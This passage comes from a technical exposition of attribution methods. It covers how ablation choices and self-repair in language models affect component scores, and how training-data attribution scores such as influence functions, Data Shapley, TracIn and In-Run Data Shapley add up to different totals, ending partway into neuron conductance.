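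The choice also affects where a fact appears to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. When they hid the subject with random noise, restoring the best group at the last word recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer. With an optimal constant, the best group recovered 42.6%, while the average for a range of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

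These results show that much of an ordinary ablation score can come from the replacement value, but the optimal score isn't right for every purpose. Suppose a component outputs 2 on every prompt of a task, and the model fails without that 2. The optimal constant is 2, so the score is zero. That score correctly shows that the component carries no information about the prompt, but it would mislead someone who plans to delete the component without adding a constant 2 in its place.

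### Direct and total effects

Even with a fixed replacement, there are two ways to measure a component's effect. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the model's output when all later layers recompute their outputs. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component keeps its output from the original run.

The direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer. A word's logit, the raw score that the model later turns into a probability, is a sum of contributions from the components:

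$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j c_j \cdot w.$$

Ignoring constant terms, component $j$ contributes $c_j \cdot w / \sigma$ to this word's logit. Here $c_j$ is the component's output at the last position, $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalisation. Zeroing the component with everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly $c_j \cdot w / \sigma$.

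One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of an input they use. Often it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define *self-repair* as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. They give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word. When they replace its output with the output on unrelated text, its contribution falls to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE} \approx -0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the loss, and the ablation score alone would not reveal it.

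### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and when the researchers ablated them, the backup heads began to contribute more.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for, and replaced the output of a whole layer with its output on other prompts. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout could not be the cause, as researchers had suspected it was.

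The late MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, they often lowered the logit of the word the model was about to choose, and after an ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and nearly all of that compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

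Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair happens with single heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B and models from several other families, they ablated heads one at a time and looked at the 2% of words where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes later layers overcompensated, and the correct word's logit rose after the ablation.

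Part of the repair needs no other component to respond. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so the 2% change in scale offsets almost 0.2 of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

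They traced another part to small sets of neurons that counteract the head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

### Backup or standing opposition

The head with a direct effect of 0.5 can lose only 0.2 in two quite different ways. Another unit may be idle until the head disappears and then take over part of its job. Or a unit may oppose the head all along and stop when the head's signal is gone. Counting only these two contributions to the logit gives:

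| | Head | Later unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Opposition, intact model | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Opposition, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum falls by 0.2 in both cases. Telling them apart requires measuring the later unit in the intact model and then gradually weakening the head's signal. A backup unit should stay inactive until the signal is weak enough, whereas the effect of a unit that always opposes the head should shrink in proportion to the signal.

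Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran such a test by asking four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to values between their activation on the statement (a dose of $\lambda = 1$) and their activation on its partner ($\lambda = -1$). The midpoint, $\lambda = 0$, carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

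At each dose they measured how much each of 81 later units supported the right answer. These units were mostly neurons, along with some directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks. A straight line described the responses well:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A unit with negative $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*, which supports the answer more as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an intercept of about $-0.39$ and a slope of about $-0.40$, so it lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and by almost nothing at $\lambda = -1$. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance in responses at two doses in between, depending on the model.

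The evidence on attention heads comes from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues used two name movers as the core and tested the ten heads in later layers of the published circuit. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and earlier work had classed five of these as backups. A head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict had by far the steepest slope.

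These experiments suggest that most of the units tested respond by degrees all the time, rather than switching on as backups after a loss. The neurons that Rushing and Nanda found and the late MLP layers in the Hydra experiments also fit this pattern. But a unit with a negative slope can still support the right answer. By its fitted line, one attention direction in Mistral did so by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 at the midpoint. Such a unit is better described as contributing more as the core contributes less, which is close to what people meant by a backup.

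Ahmad and colleagues also chose only units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units. A quadratic curve predicted the intermediate doses better than the line did, although the curvature was small. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out units that have no role in the intact model and become active only under ablation. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This is consistent with the estimate of 30%, because swapping in a natural activation does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does.

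Their scale also shows why ablation results are noisy. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements and $d$ is the partner's activation minus its own, then setting the neuron to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{d}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 on one statement and 1 on its partner, mean ablation sets it to 2, a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of $-2$ on the first statement, which goes past the partner's value and exaggerates the opposite signal, and a dose of $+2$ on the partner, which exaggerates the original signal. Resampling from the pair gives $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Even mean ablation is neutral only on average. For one of the two name movers, the mean-ablation dose fell outside the range from $-1$ to $1$ on 40% of the prompt pairs.

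### What this means for sensitivity

If the baseline is the same model with one component ablated, the total effect automatically satisfies sensitivity, because a component's score is the difference that ablating it makes. Satisfying sensitivity therefore doesn't rule out the problems above, which concern how to interpret that difference.

A head can contribute 0.5 to the right answer and still score zero if later units make up for all of it. If those units are backups, the score resembles the zero leave-one-out effect of a duplicated training example, where the contribution matters but something else can supply it. If they are standing counterweights, they cancel the head's contribution in the intact model too, so the output doesn't depend on the head. Similarly, the score of 0.2 in the example understates the head's contribution if the later unit is a backup, but is the correct net effect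 if the unit is a counterweight. A score meant to describe what the head itself writes should therefore be the direct effect, 0.5.

Ablation can also make the opposite error and give a high score to a component that carries no information about the input. Suppose $A = 2$ on every input and the model computes $x + 10(A - 2)^2$. Its output is always $x$, but zero ablation adds 40 because the later computation receives a value that never occurs in normal use. Mean, resample and optimal ablation all give the component a score of zero. So whether the dummy axiom applies to this component depends on the replacement value.

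The measured effect of removing a component can even have the wrong sign. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could change in response. On some words the correct logit rose, even though the head had been adding to it. Replacing the activation with a more realistic value than zero reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Li and Janson note that a neuron's activation can nearly always be worked out from the others in its layer, so almost any change to a single neuron creates a combination the model has never produced.

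Self-repair often causes only limited problems for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair rarely hides them. It is a bigger problem for borderline components, and for anyone who reads the scores as exact shares of credit.

### What to report about a removal

A reader can interpret an ablation score only if the report states:

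- **The unit and its positions.** Say whether the ablation covers every word position or only the last. Li and Janson leave the start-of-text position alone, because its activation is the same for every prompt.
- **The replacement and its source.** For a mean, name the data behind it. For resampling, give the number of samples, and for matched prompts, describe how they differ.
- **What may respond.** State whether later components and the normalisation scale react or keep their original values.
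- **The output measured.** Distance from the model's original predictions and accuracy on the true labels can disagree. A component that adds harmless noise matters for the first but not for the second.
- **Both effects.** Give the direct and total effects together, with their spread across prompts, since an average can hide prompts where later layers overcompensate.
- **A second replacement.** If the ranking changes between, say, mean and resample ablation, it depends on the replacement as well as the component.
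- **Distance from normal use.** Compare the replacement with the component's usual activations, and check how much the size of the residual stream changes.

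## Setting the total that training-example scores must reach

Completeness compares two outputs of the same model when it is applied to input features, but for training examples it has to compare the trained model with a reference model. The reference could be a model trained on no data, the network before its first training step, or a model trained on different data. Each choice sets a different total for the scores, and some common scores sum to zero regardless of the model's outputs.

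A very small model shows the differences. Its training data are 1, 2 and 6, and it outputs the number $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ over the training values $y$. The output is their mean, 3.

| Score | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | −2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, $v(\emptyset) = 0$ | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 |

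An influence score here estimates the effect of having the example in the data, so it includes the example's weight of $1/3$. The value 2 lowers the mean, so its score is negative in the first two rows. Its score is positive in the third row because the Shapley values must also add up to the output, which is 3.

### What no data is worth

In Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in *What is your data worth?* (2019), efficiency requires

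$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

The first term is the performance of the trained model. The second, the performance with no training data, has to be chosen, because many learning algorithms produce nothing from an empty data set. For example, the mean of no numbers is undefined.

The decision shifts every score by the same amount. The value $v(\emptyset)$ enters an example's Shapley value only through the orders in which that example arrives first, and these make up $1/n$ of all orders. Setting $v(\emptyset) = b$ instead of 0 therefore lowers each score by $b/n$:

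| $v(\emptyset)$ | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |

The ranking stays the same, but the value 2 changes from helpful to harmful once $b$ exceeds 0.75. In the last row, the Shapley values are exactly 2.25 times the influence scores.

The sign of a score matters because people act on it. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 images of skin lesions through a web search, scored them, deleted those with negative scores and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores. After retraining, accuracy on expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. There were seven kinds of lesion, so random guessing is right one time in seven. Setting the value of no data to 0 instead of 1/7 would add about 0.00012 to every score, roughly half of the average score, which would change both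 the deletions and the weights. Their algorithm uses the performance of the untrained predictor as $v(\emptyset)$, and a faster variant starts every ordering of the examples from new random parameters.

The choice also changes comparisons between tasks. In another of their experiments, a breast cancer model trained on 1,000 patient records reached 68.7% accuracy, and a skin cancer model trained on 1,000 records reached 56.4%. If an empty training set is scored at 0, the average breast cancer record is worth 1.2 times the average skin cancer record. If it is scored at 50%, the accuracy of a coin flip, the ratio is 2.9.

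A convention can hide this decision. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) defines a data point's value as its average Shapley value over random data sets. For estimating a mean $\mu$, the paper uses the utility $v(S) = R^2 - \lVert\hat\mu_S - \mu\rVert^2$, where $\hat\mu_S$ is the mean of the subset $S$ and $R^2$ is the average squared distance of a random point from $\mu$. It sets $v(\emptyset) = 0$ by convention. A single random point has an average utility of $R^2 - R^2 = 0$, so the convention gives the empty set the same utility as one random point has on average.

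The total also matters more than Ghorbani and Zou's argument for the Shapley value suggests. They claim that the dummy axiom, symmetry and additivity determine the scores up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out effects satisfy all three axioms, yet in the example the leave-one-out scores $(-1, -0.5, 1.5)$ are not a multiple of the Shapley values $(-0.5, 0.25, 3.25)$. Only efficiency, the axiom that sets the total, excludes leave-one-out effects. Whether to require efficiency is a separate decision.

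### Why influence scores sum to zero

Let the training loss be the average $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i, \theta)$, and let $m$ be the result of interest, such as the output. The influence formula derived earlier, multiplied by the example's weight of $1/n$, gives each example the score

$$a_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i, \theta^*).$$

Only the last factor differs between examples, so the sum is

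$$\sum_i a_i = -\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla\ell(z_i, \theta^*)\Big) = -\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*) = 0,$$

because the gradient of the training loss is zero at the optimum. In other words, doubling the weight of every example doesn't move the optimum. Influence scores measure the effects of changes in weight, and equal proportional changes have no combined effect.

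*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that a group of related examples can affect a prediction far more than the sum of their separate effects suggests. The full training set is the extreme case, because its influence scores sum to zero even though there would be no trained model without it.

Leave-one-out effects sum to zero when the model outputs the mean of its training examples, but not in general. If the model outputs the median of 1, 2 and 6, which is 2, the effects are −2, −1.5 and 0.5, which sum to −3.

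Weight decay changes the result for influence scores. Suppose training minimises $L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. At the optimum the data gradient no longer vanishes but balances the penalty, $\nabla L(\theta^*) = -\lambda\theta^*$. With $H_\lambda = H + \lambda I$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_i a_i = \lambda\,\nabla m^\top H_\lambda^{-1}\,\theta^*.$$

In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the output falls to 1.5 and the scores are $-1/12$, $1/12$ and $3/4$. Their sum, 0.75, measures how the output would respond if all the data gained weight relative to the penalty. It does not equal the output or the output's difference from any natural baseline. If the penalty were scored as a fourth unit, its score would be −0.75 and the sum would return to zero.

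Damping does not change the sum, because it changes $H$ in the formula but leaves the gradient at the optimum equal to zero. Stopping early does change the sum. If training without weight decay stops at $\theta = 2$, the scores are $-1/3$, 0 and $4/3$, which sum to 1, the distance from $\theta$ to the optimum.

### Dividing the fall in loss during training

A training run has an obvious reference model, the network before the first step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used it to define TracIn. In the idealised version, training uses one example per step, and each example gets credit for the fall in test loss at its own steps:

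$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z}\big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big].$$

Here $z'$ is the test example and $w_t$ are the parameters before step $t$. Summing all the training examples' scores cancels every intermediate loss and leaves the total fall in the test example's loss, $\ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$.

We can apply this to the mean by tracking the output instead of a loss. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and we process the values 1, 2 and 6 with step sizes 1, $\frac12$ and $\frac13$. After each step, $\theta$ is the mean of the values so far. The output goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 3, so the scores are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. These are the marginal contributions when the values arrive in this order, and averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley values in the first table. If $\theta$ starts at 10, the scores are −9, 0.5 and 1.5, and they total −7 instead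 of 3.

Ordinary training uses minibatches, groups of examples that move the parameters together. Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the members of a group. They therefore use a first-order approximation, which splits into one term per example. If $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ just before step $t$, the score is

$$\sum_{t:\,z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z'),$$

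where $B_t$ is the minibatch, $b$ its size and $\eta_t$ the step size. This breaks the equality, because the formula uses the test gradient at the start of the step even though the gradient changes during it. Suppose one step on all three values takes $\theta$ from 0 to 3, and the test value is 3. The test loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$ falls by 4.5, but the scores are 1, 2 and 6, which sum to 9.

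Real steps are much smaller. On a handwritten-digit model, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss, over individual steps and 100 test images. This supports the approximation but doesn't show that the estimates add up to the right total, because the correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the true change, as in the example.

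The practical version computes these gradients only for a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. With $c$ running over the checkpoints, the score is

$$\sum_{c}\eta_c\; g_c(z)\cdot g_c(z').$$

Garima and colleagues derive an approximate version of the equality by assuming that, between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and keeps the step size constant. Even then, the timing of the checkpoints matters. In the one-step example, with a single checkpoint after the step and the output in place of the loss, the scores are $-2/3$, $-1/3$ and 1. They equal the influence scores and sum to 0, although the output rose by 3. At any checkpoint, the sum contains the gradient of the whole training loss, which approaches zero as training converges.

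In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Garima and colleagues used only every thirtieth checkpoint and the network's last layer, so there was no reason to expect the scores to sum to the fall in loss. The scores still worked well for finding deliberately mislabeled images. More than 80% of these appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results, so this task evidently doesn't depend on the total.

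### A separate game for every training step

Game theory offers a way to divide a minibatch's effect. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, treats each step as a game among the members of the minibatch. For a subset $S$ of the minibatch, the utility is the fall in test loss if only $S$ contributes to the update:

$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(w_t, z') - \ell\Big(w_t - \eta_t\sum_{z \in S}\nabla\ell(w_t, z),\; z'\Big).$$

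(Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. The order here makes helpful examples positive, and $\eta_t$ now includes the division by the minibatch size.) An update with no examples leaves the model unchanged, so $U^{(t)}(\emptyset) = 0$ does not have to be set by convention. Each example's final score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. By efficiency, these scores sum to the fall in loss over the whole run.

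Computing the Shapley values exactly would require trying every subset of every minibatch. Wang and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a quadratic around $w_t$, which gives each example in the minibatch the score

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t, z) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z)^\top H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t}\nabla\ell(w_t, z_j),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term is the same as first-order TracIn. The second corrects for the other members of the minibatch, and usually lowers the scores of similar examples that appear together. In the one-step example it subtracts 0.5, 1 and 3 from the first-order scores of 1, 2 and 6. What remains is 0.5, 1 and 3, which sums to exactly 4.5 because the test loss is quadratic. For GPT-2, the relative error in the loss change was generally below 10% with the first term alone and below 4% with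 both.

Even for the same model and the same total, these scores differ from Shapley values based on retraining. If we track the output, the single step from 0 to 3 gives scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 2, while the Shapley values are −0.5, 0.25 and 3.25. If we leave the 6 out of the step, we still divide by three and get $(1 + 2)/3 = 1$, whereas retraining without it gives 1.5 because the mean is then over two examples.

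It is misleading to interpret the sum of a subset's step utilities as the loss change of a run that uses only that subset, as Wang and colleagues do, because each game starts from the actual parameters $w_t$, which the omitted examples helped to produce. In the run that processes 1, 2 and 6 in turn, the 6 raises the output from 1.5 to 3, whereas a run that used only the 6 would end at 6.

A fixed total also doesn't guarantee a stable division. Suppose training continues after reaching 3, with the same full-batch step. The output no longer changes, but every further step adds the influence scores to the running totals:

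| Steps | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | −5.67 | −2.33 | 11 | 3 |

The training examples' effects cancel out, so the model doesn't change, but the scores still measure each example's effect. Scores for a test loss behave the same way unless the test gradient also goes to zero.

Adding up over steps has the advantage of making subtotals meaningful. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources, and tracked each source's contribution to a mathematical test text. Papers from arXiv contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages helped in the first few steps, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect.

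About 16% of the training texts had negative scores in total. A new model trained without these texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering by influence functions also helped, though slightly less. The experiment supports using the sign of the scores but can't confirm their sizes, because the filter used only the sign.

### A baseline made of data

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, object that leave-one-out effects don't capture the combined influence of training examples. In their illustration, a regression curve passes exactly through a training point A. Removing A and retraining doesn't change the curve, so A has no leave-one-out effect on the prediction at a nearby test point B, even though A and its two neighbours together support that prediction.

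Influence functions give the same answer. With squared error, an example's influence is proportional to the difference between its label and the model's prediction, so an example that the model fits perfectly gets a score of zero for every test point. For example, adding a 3 to the data 1, 2 and 6 leaves the mean at 3, so the new value's influence and leave-one-out effect are both zero, but its Shapley value with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is 0.75.

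The method that Yang and colleagues propose extends integrated gradients to training data. The baseline data set keeps every input but replaces the labels $y_i$ with baseline labels $\bar y_i$. The labels then move gradually back, usually along the straight line $\rho_i(t) = t y_i + (1 - t)\bar y_i$, and the score adds up each label's effect on the way:

$$I_i = -\int_0^1 G(t)\,H(t)^{-1}\,J_i(t)\,\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

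$J_i(t)$ is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes with label $i$, $H(t)^{-1}$ converts this rate into a change in the best parameters, and the test gradient $G(t)$ converts that change into a change in test loss. The scores sum to the actual model's test loss minus the test loss of a model trained on the baseline labels.

If we track the output in the mean example and set every baseline label to $b$, each score is $(y_i - b)/3$. The scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 2 for $b = 0$, and they equal the influence scores for $b = 3$. Yang and colleagues prove that, for squared error, the influence function is a one-step approximation to their integral when the baseline labels are the model's own predictions. The influence scores therefore also sum to zero because training on those predictions produces the same model, which leaves no difference in output to divide among the examples.

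For the baseline in their experiments, they first make the model worse on the test example while trying to preserve its fit to the training data:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta\; -L^{\text{test}}(z';\theta) + \lambda L^{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The predictions of this damaged model become the baseline labels, so the total depends on how damaged the model is, which is controlled by $\lambda$ and the number of training passes. Each test example also has its own baseline, so adding scores across test examples doesn't give the difference from any single reference model. The implementation uses a few points on the path, with one pass of training for each, and approximates the Hessian, so even for one test example the scores only approximately sum to the total.

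Yang and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the loss of models trained on 5,000 random subsets of the data. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Task | Integrated Influence | Influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, little label noise | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 |
| Linear regression, noisy training labels | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| Same, with cleaner test labels | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 |
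| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.138 |

The new method clearly helps when the training labels are noisy. On the neural network it ranked first, but its correlation was still weak. The test also provides little evidence about which total to choose. If the subsets all have the same size, adding a constant to every score changes the total but leaves the rank correlation the same.

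### Separate terms for initialisation and weight decay

The totals above charge all of the difference between two models to the data. ExPLAIND, a framework that Eichin, Du and colleagues presented in *ExPLAIND* (2026), also covers weight decay and the starting point. For a model trained for $N$ steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the output on input $x$ is

$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{k}\sum_{s}\phi^{\text{test}}_s(x)\cdot\phi^{\text{train}}_s(x_k) - \sum_{s}\phi^{\text{test}}_s(x)\cdot r_s.$$

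The first term is the output before training. In the double sum, $\phi^{\text{train}}_s(x_k)$ is the part of step $s$ that comes from example $k$, including what momentum carries over from earlier steps. The factor $\phi^{\text{test}}_s(x)$ is the gradient of the output, averaged along the straight line between the parameters before and after the step. The last sum contains the effect of weight decay, with $r_s = \alpha_s\lambda\theta_s$ for learning rate $\alpha_s$.

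Suppose the mean model starts at $\theta_0 = 1$ and takes one plain gradient step that would carry it to 3, while weight decay pulls it back by 0.1. The values 1, 2 and 6 contribute 0, 1/3 and 5/3, and the output is

$$1 + \Big(0 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{5}{3}\Big) - 0.1 = 2.9.$$

The data scores sum to 2, which is neither the output nor its change from the start.

Averaging the gradient along the step also removes the error in first-order TracIn. The same decomposition works for a test loss. In the earlier step from 0 to 3, it gives scores of 0.5, 1 and 3, the same as the second-order Shapley scores. It also works for minibatches, because the update is a sum over examples even when the exact loss change isn't.

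Each product in the double sum is itself a sum over parameters, so there is one score for every combination of example, step and parameter. Adding up over the other two dimensions gives a score for an example, a step or a part of the network. Eichin and colleagues checked the equality on three small models. When they approximated each average gradient with 100 points, the sums reproduced every classification. With 10 points, the sums agreed with a transformer for modular addition on only 74.8% of its answers. Storing all the scores requires memory proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, parameters, examples and outputs, so large models need coarser groups or fewer steps.

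Scores can sum exactly to the total without equaling the effects of removing each example. Like Adam, AdamW rescales updates by the gradient history, to which all examples contribute. An example with very large gradients therefore shrinks the updates from other examples, but ExPLAIND treats the rescaling as fixed and doesn't count this effect in any example's score.

### Credit for architecture and pretraining

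None of these formulas has a term for the architecture, because both models in each comparison share it. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the architecture, the training algorithm and even the random seed can significantly affect an example's influence, but they follow the usual practice of treating all three as fixed. Scoring the architecture would require comparing it with a specific alternative, such as a linear model, because a network can't exist without an architecture.

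Pretraining is harder to leave out because it uses other people's data. For the skin lesions, Ghorbani and Zou took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only its top layer. They divided the entire improvement over an untrained top layer among the 1,155 lesion images and gave the ImageNet photographs no credit, although the classifier could hardly have learned from so few images without them.

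One remedy is to make pretraining a player in the game. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.1 with neither pretraining nor new data, 0.1 with pretraining alone, 0.3 with the new data alone and 0.9 with both. If pretraining is a fixed part of the algorithm, the new data gets all of the $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If both are players, the Shapley value gives

$$\phi_{\text{data}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{pretraining}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.3) = 0.3.$$

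The total is still 0.8, but the new data loses three eighths of its credit. Measuring this requires training a model without the pretraining, which takes little compute for a small classifier but can take an impractical amount for a large language model. Methods that follow a single training run start from the pretrained model, so ExPLAIND would include that model's contribution in $f_{\theta_0}(x)$.

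### Which total suits which use

- **Dividing a payment among data providers** calls for Shapley values based on retraining, with $v(\emptyset)$ set to what the buyer could achieve without the data. That may be guessing, or a model the buyer already has. The payment then covers the improvement and nothing else.
- **Accounting for one particular model** calls for the change over its own training run. Wang and colleagues recommend In-Run Data Shapley for this, and retraining-based values for questions about a learning algorithm in general. Anyone comparing two runs should also check that they trained for similar lengths of time after convergence.
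- **Separating data from regularisation** requires a decomposition like ExPLAIND, which reports weight decay and the starting output alongside the data.
- **Explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another** suits a baseline data set chosen to produce the other answer. The choice should be part of the explanation, since a different baseline changes both the scores and their sum.
- **Finding mislabelled examples** needs only a ranking, so influence scores that sum to zero are good enough.

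Deleting every example with a negative score needs more care, because a score of zero means different things in different methods. For influence scores, it means a small change in the example's weight would have no effect. In methods that trace a single training run, it means the example's updates had no net effect on the test loss. For Shapley values, its meaning depends on $v(\emptyset)$.

Percentages depend on the baseline even more than signs do. With an empty-set value of 0, the 6 in the mean example accounts for 108% of the total. With a value of 1.5, it accounts for 183%. With a value of 3, the total is zero, so the percentage is undefined.

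## Setting the total for neurons and attention heads

The trained model stays fixed when attributing to neurons and attention heads, so their attributions can sum to the same total as those for input features, $F(x) - F(x')$. The hard part is finding a set of units that accounts for this difference exactly once.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, who defined conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divide each input feature's integrated-gradients score among the neurons through which the feature acts. Neuron $j$ in a chosen layer, with activation $y_j$, gets

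$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. If the input can affect the output only through this layer, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Adding up the conductances of the layer therefore gives the sum of the integrated gradients of the input features, which is $F(x) - F(x')$.

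The paper's example is a network that computes $y = 2x$ and then $z = \min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints max, but only min gives the values it reports.) The output rises from 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, to 1 at the input, $x = 1$. At the input, $y$ is 2 and the gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is 0, so activation times gradient gives $y$ a score of 0. Between the baseline and the input, the gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is 1 until $x = \frac12$ and 0 after that, and the gradient of $y$ with respect to $x$ is always 2. The conductance of $y$ is therefore $\int_0^{1/2} 1 \cdot 2\, d\alpha = 1$, which is the whole output.

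Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula. On the straight path, $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which $x_i$ changes with $\alpha$. By the chain rule, $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ is then the rate at which the neuron's activation changes, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

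This is a path method with the layer's activations as its features. To compute it, one runs the network on a series of inputs between the baseline and the actual input, multiplies the gradient at the neuron by the change in its activation since the previous input at each input, and adds up the products. Shrikumar and colleagues call the method neuron integrated gradients. It needs only ordinary backpropagation, whereas the original implementation was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images.

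### One total, several ways to divide it

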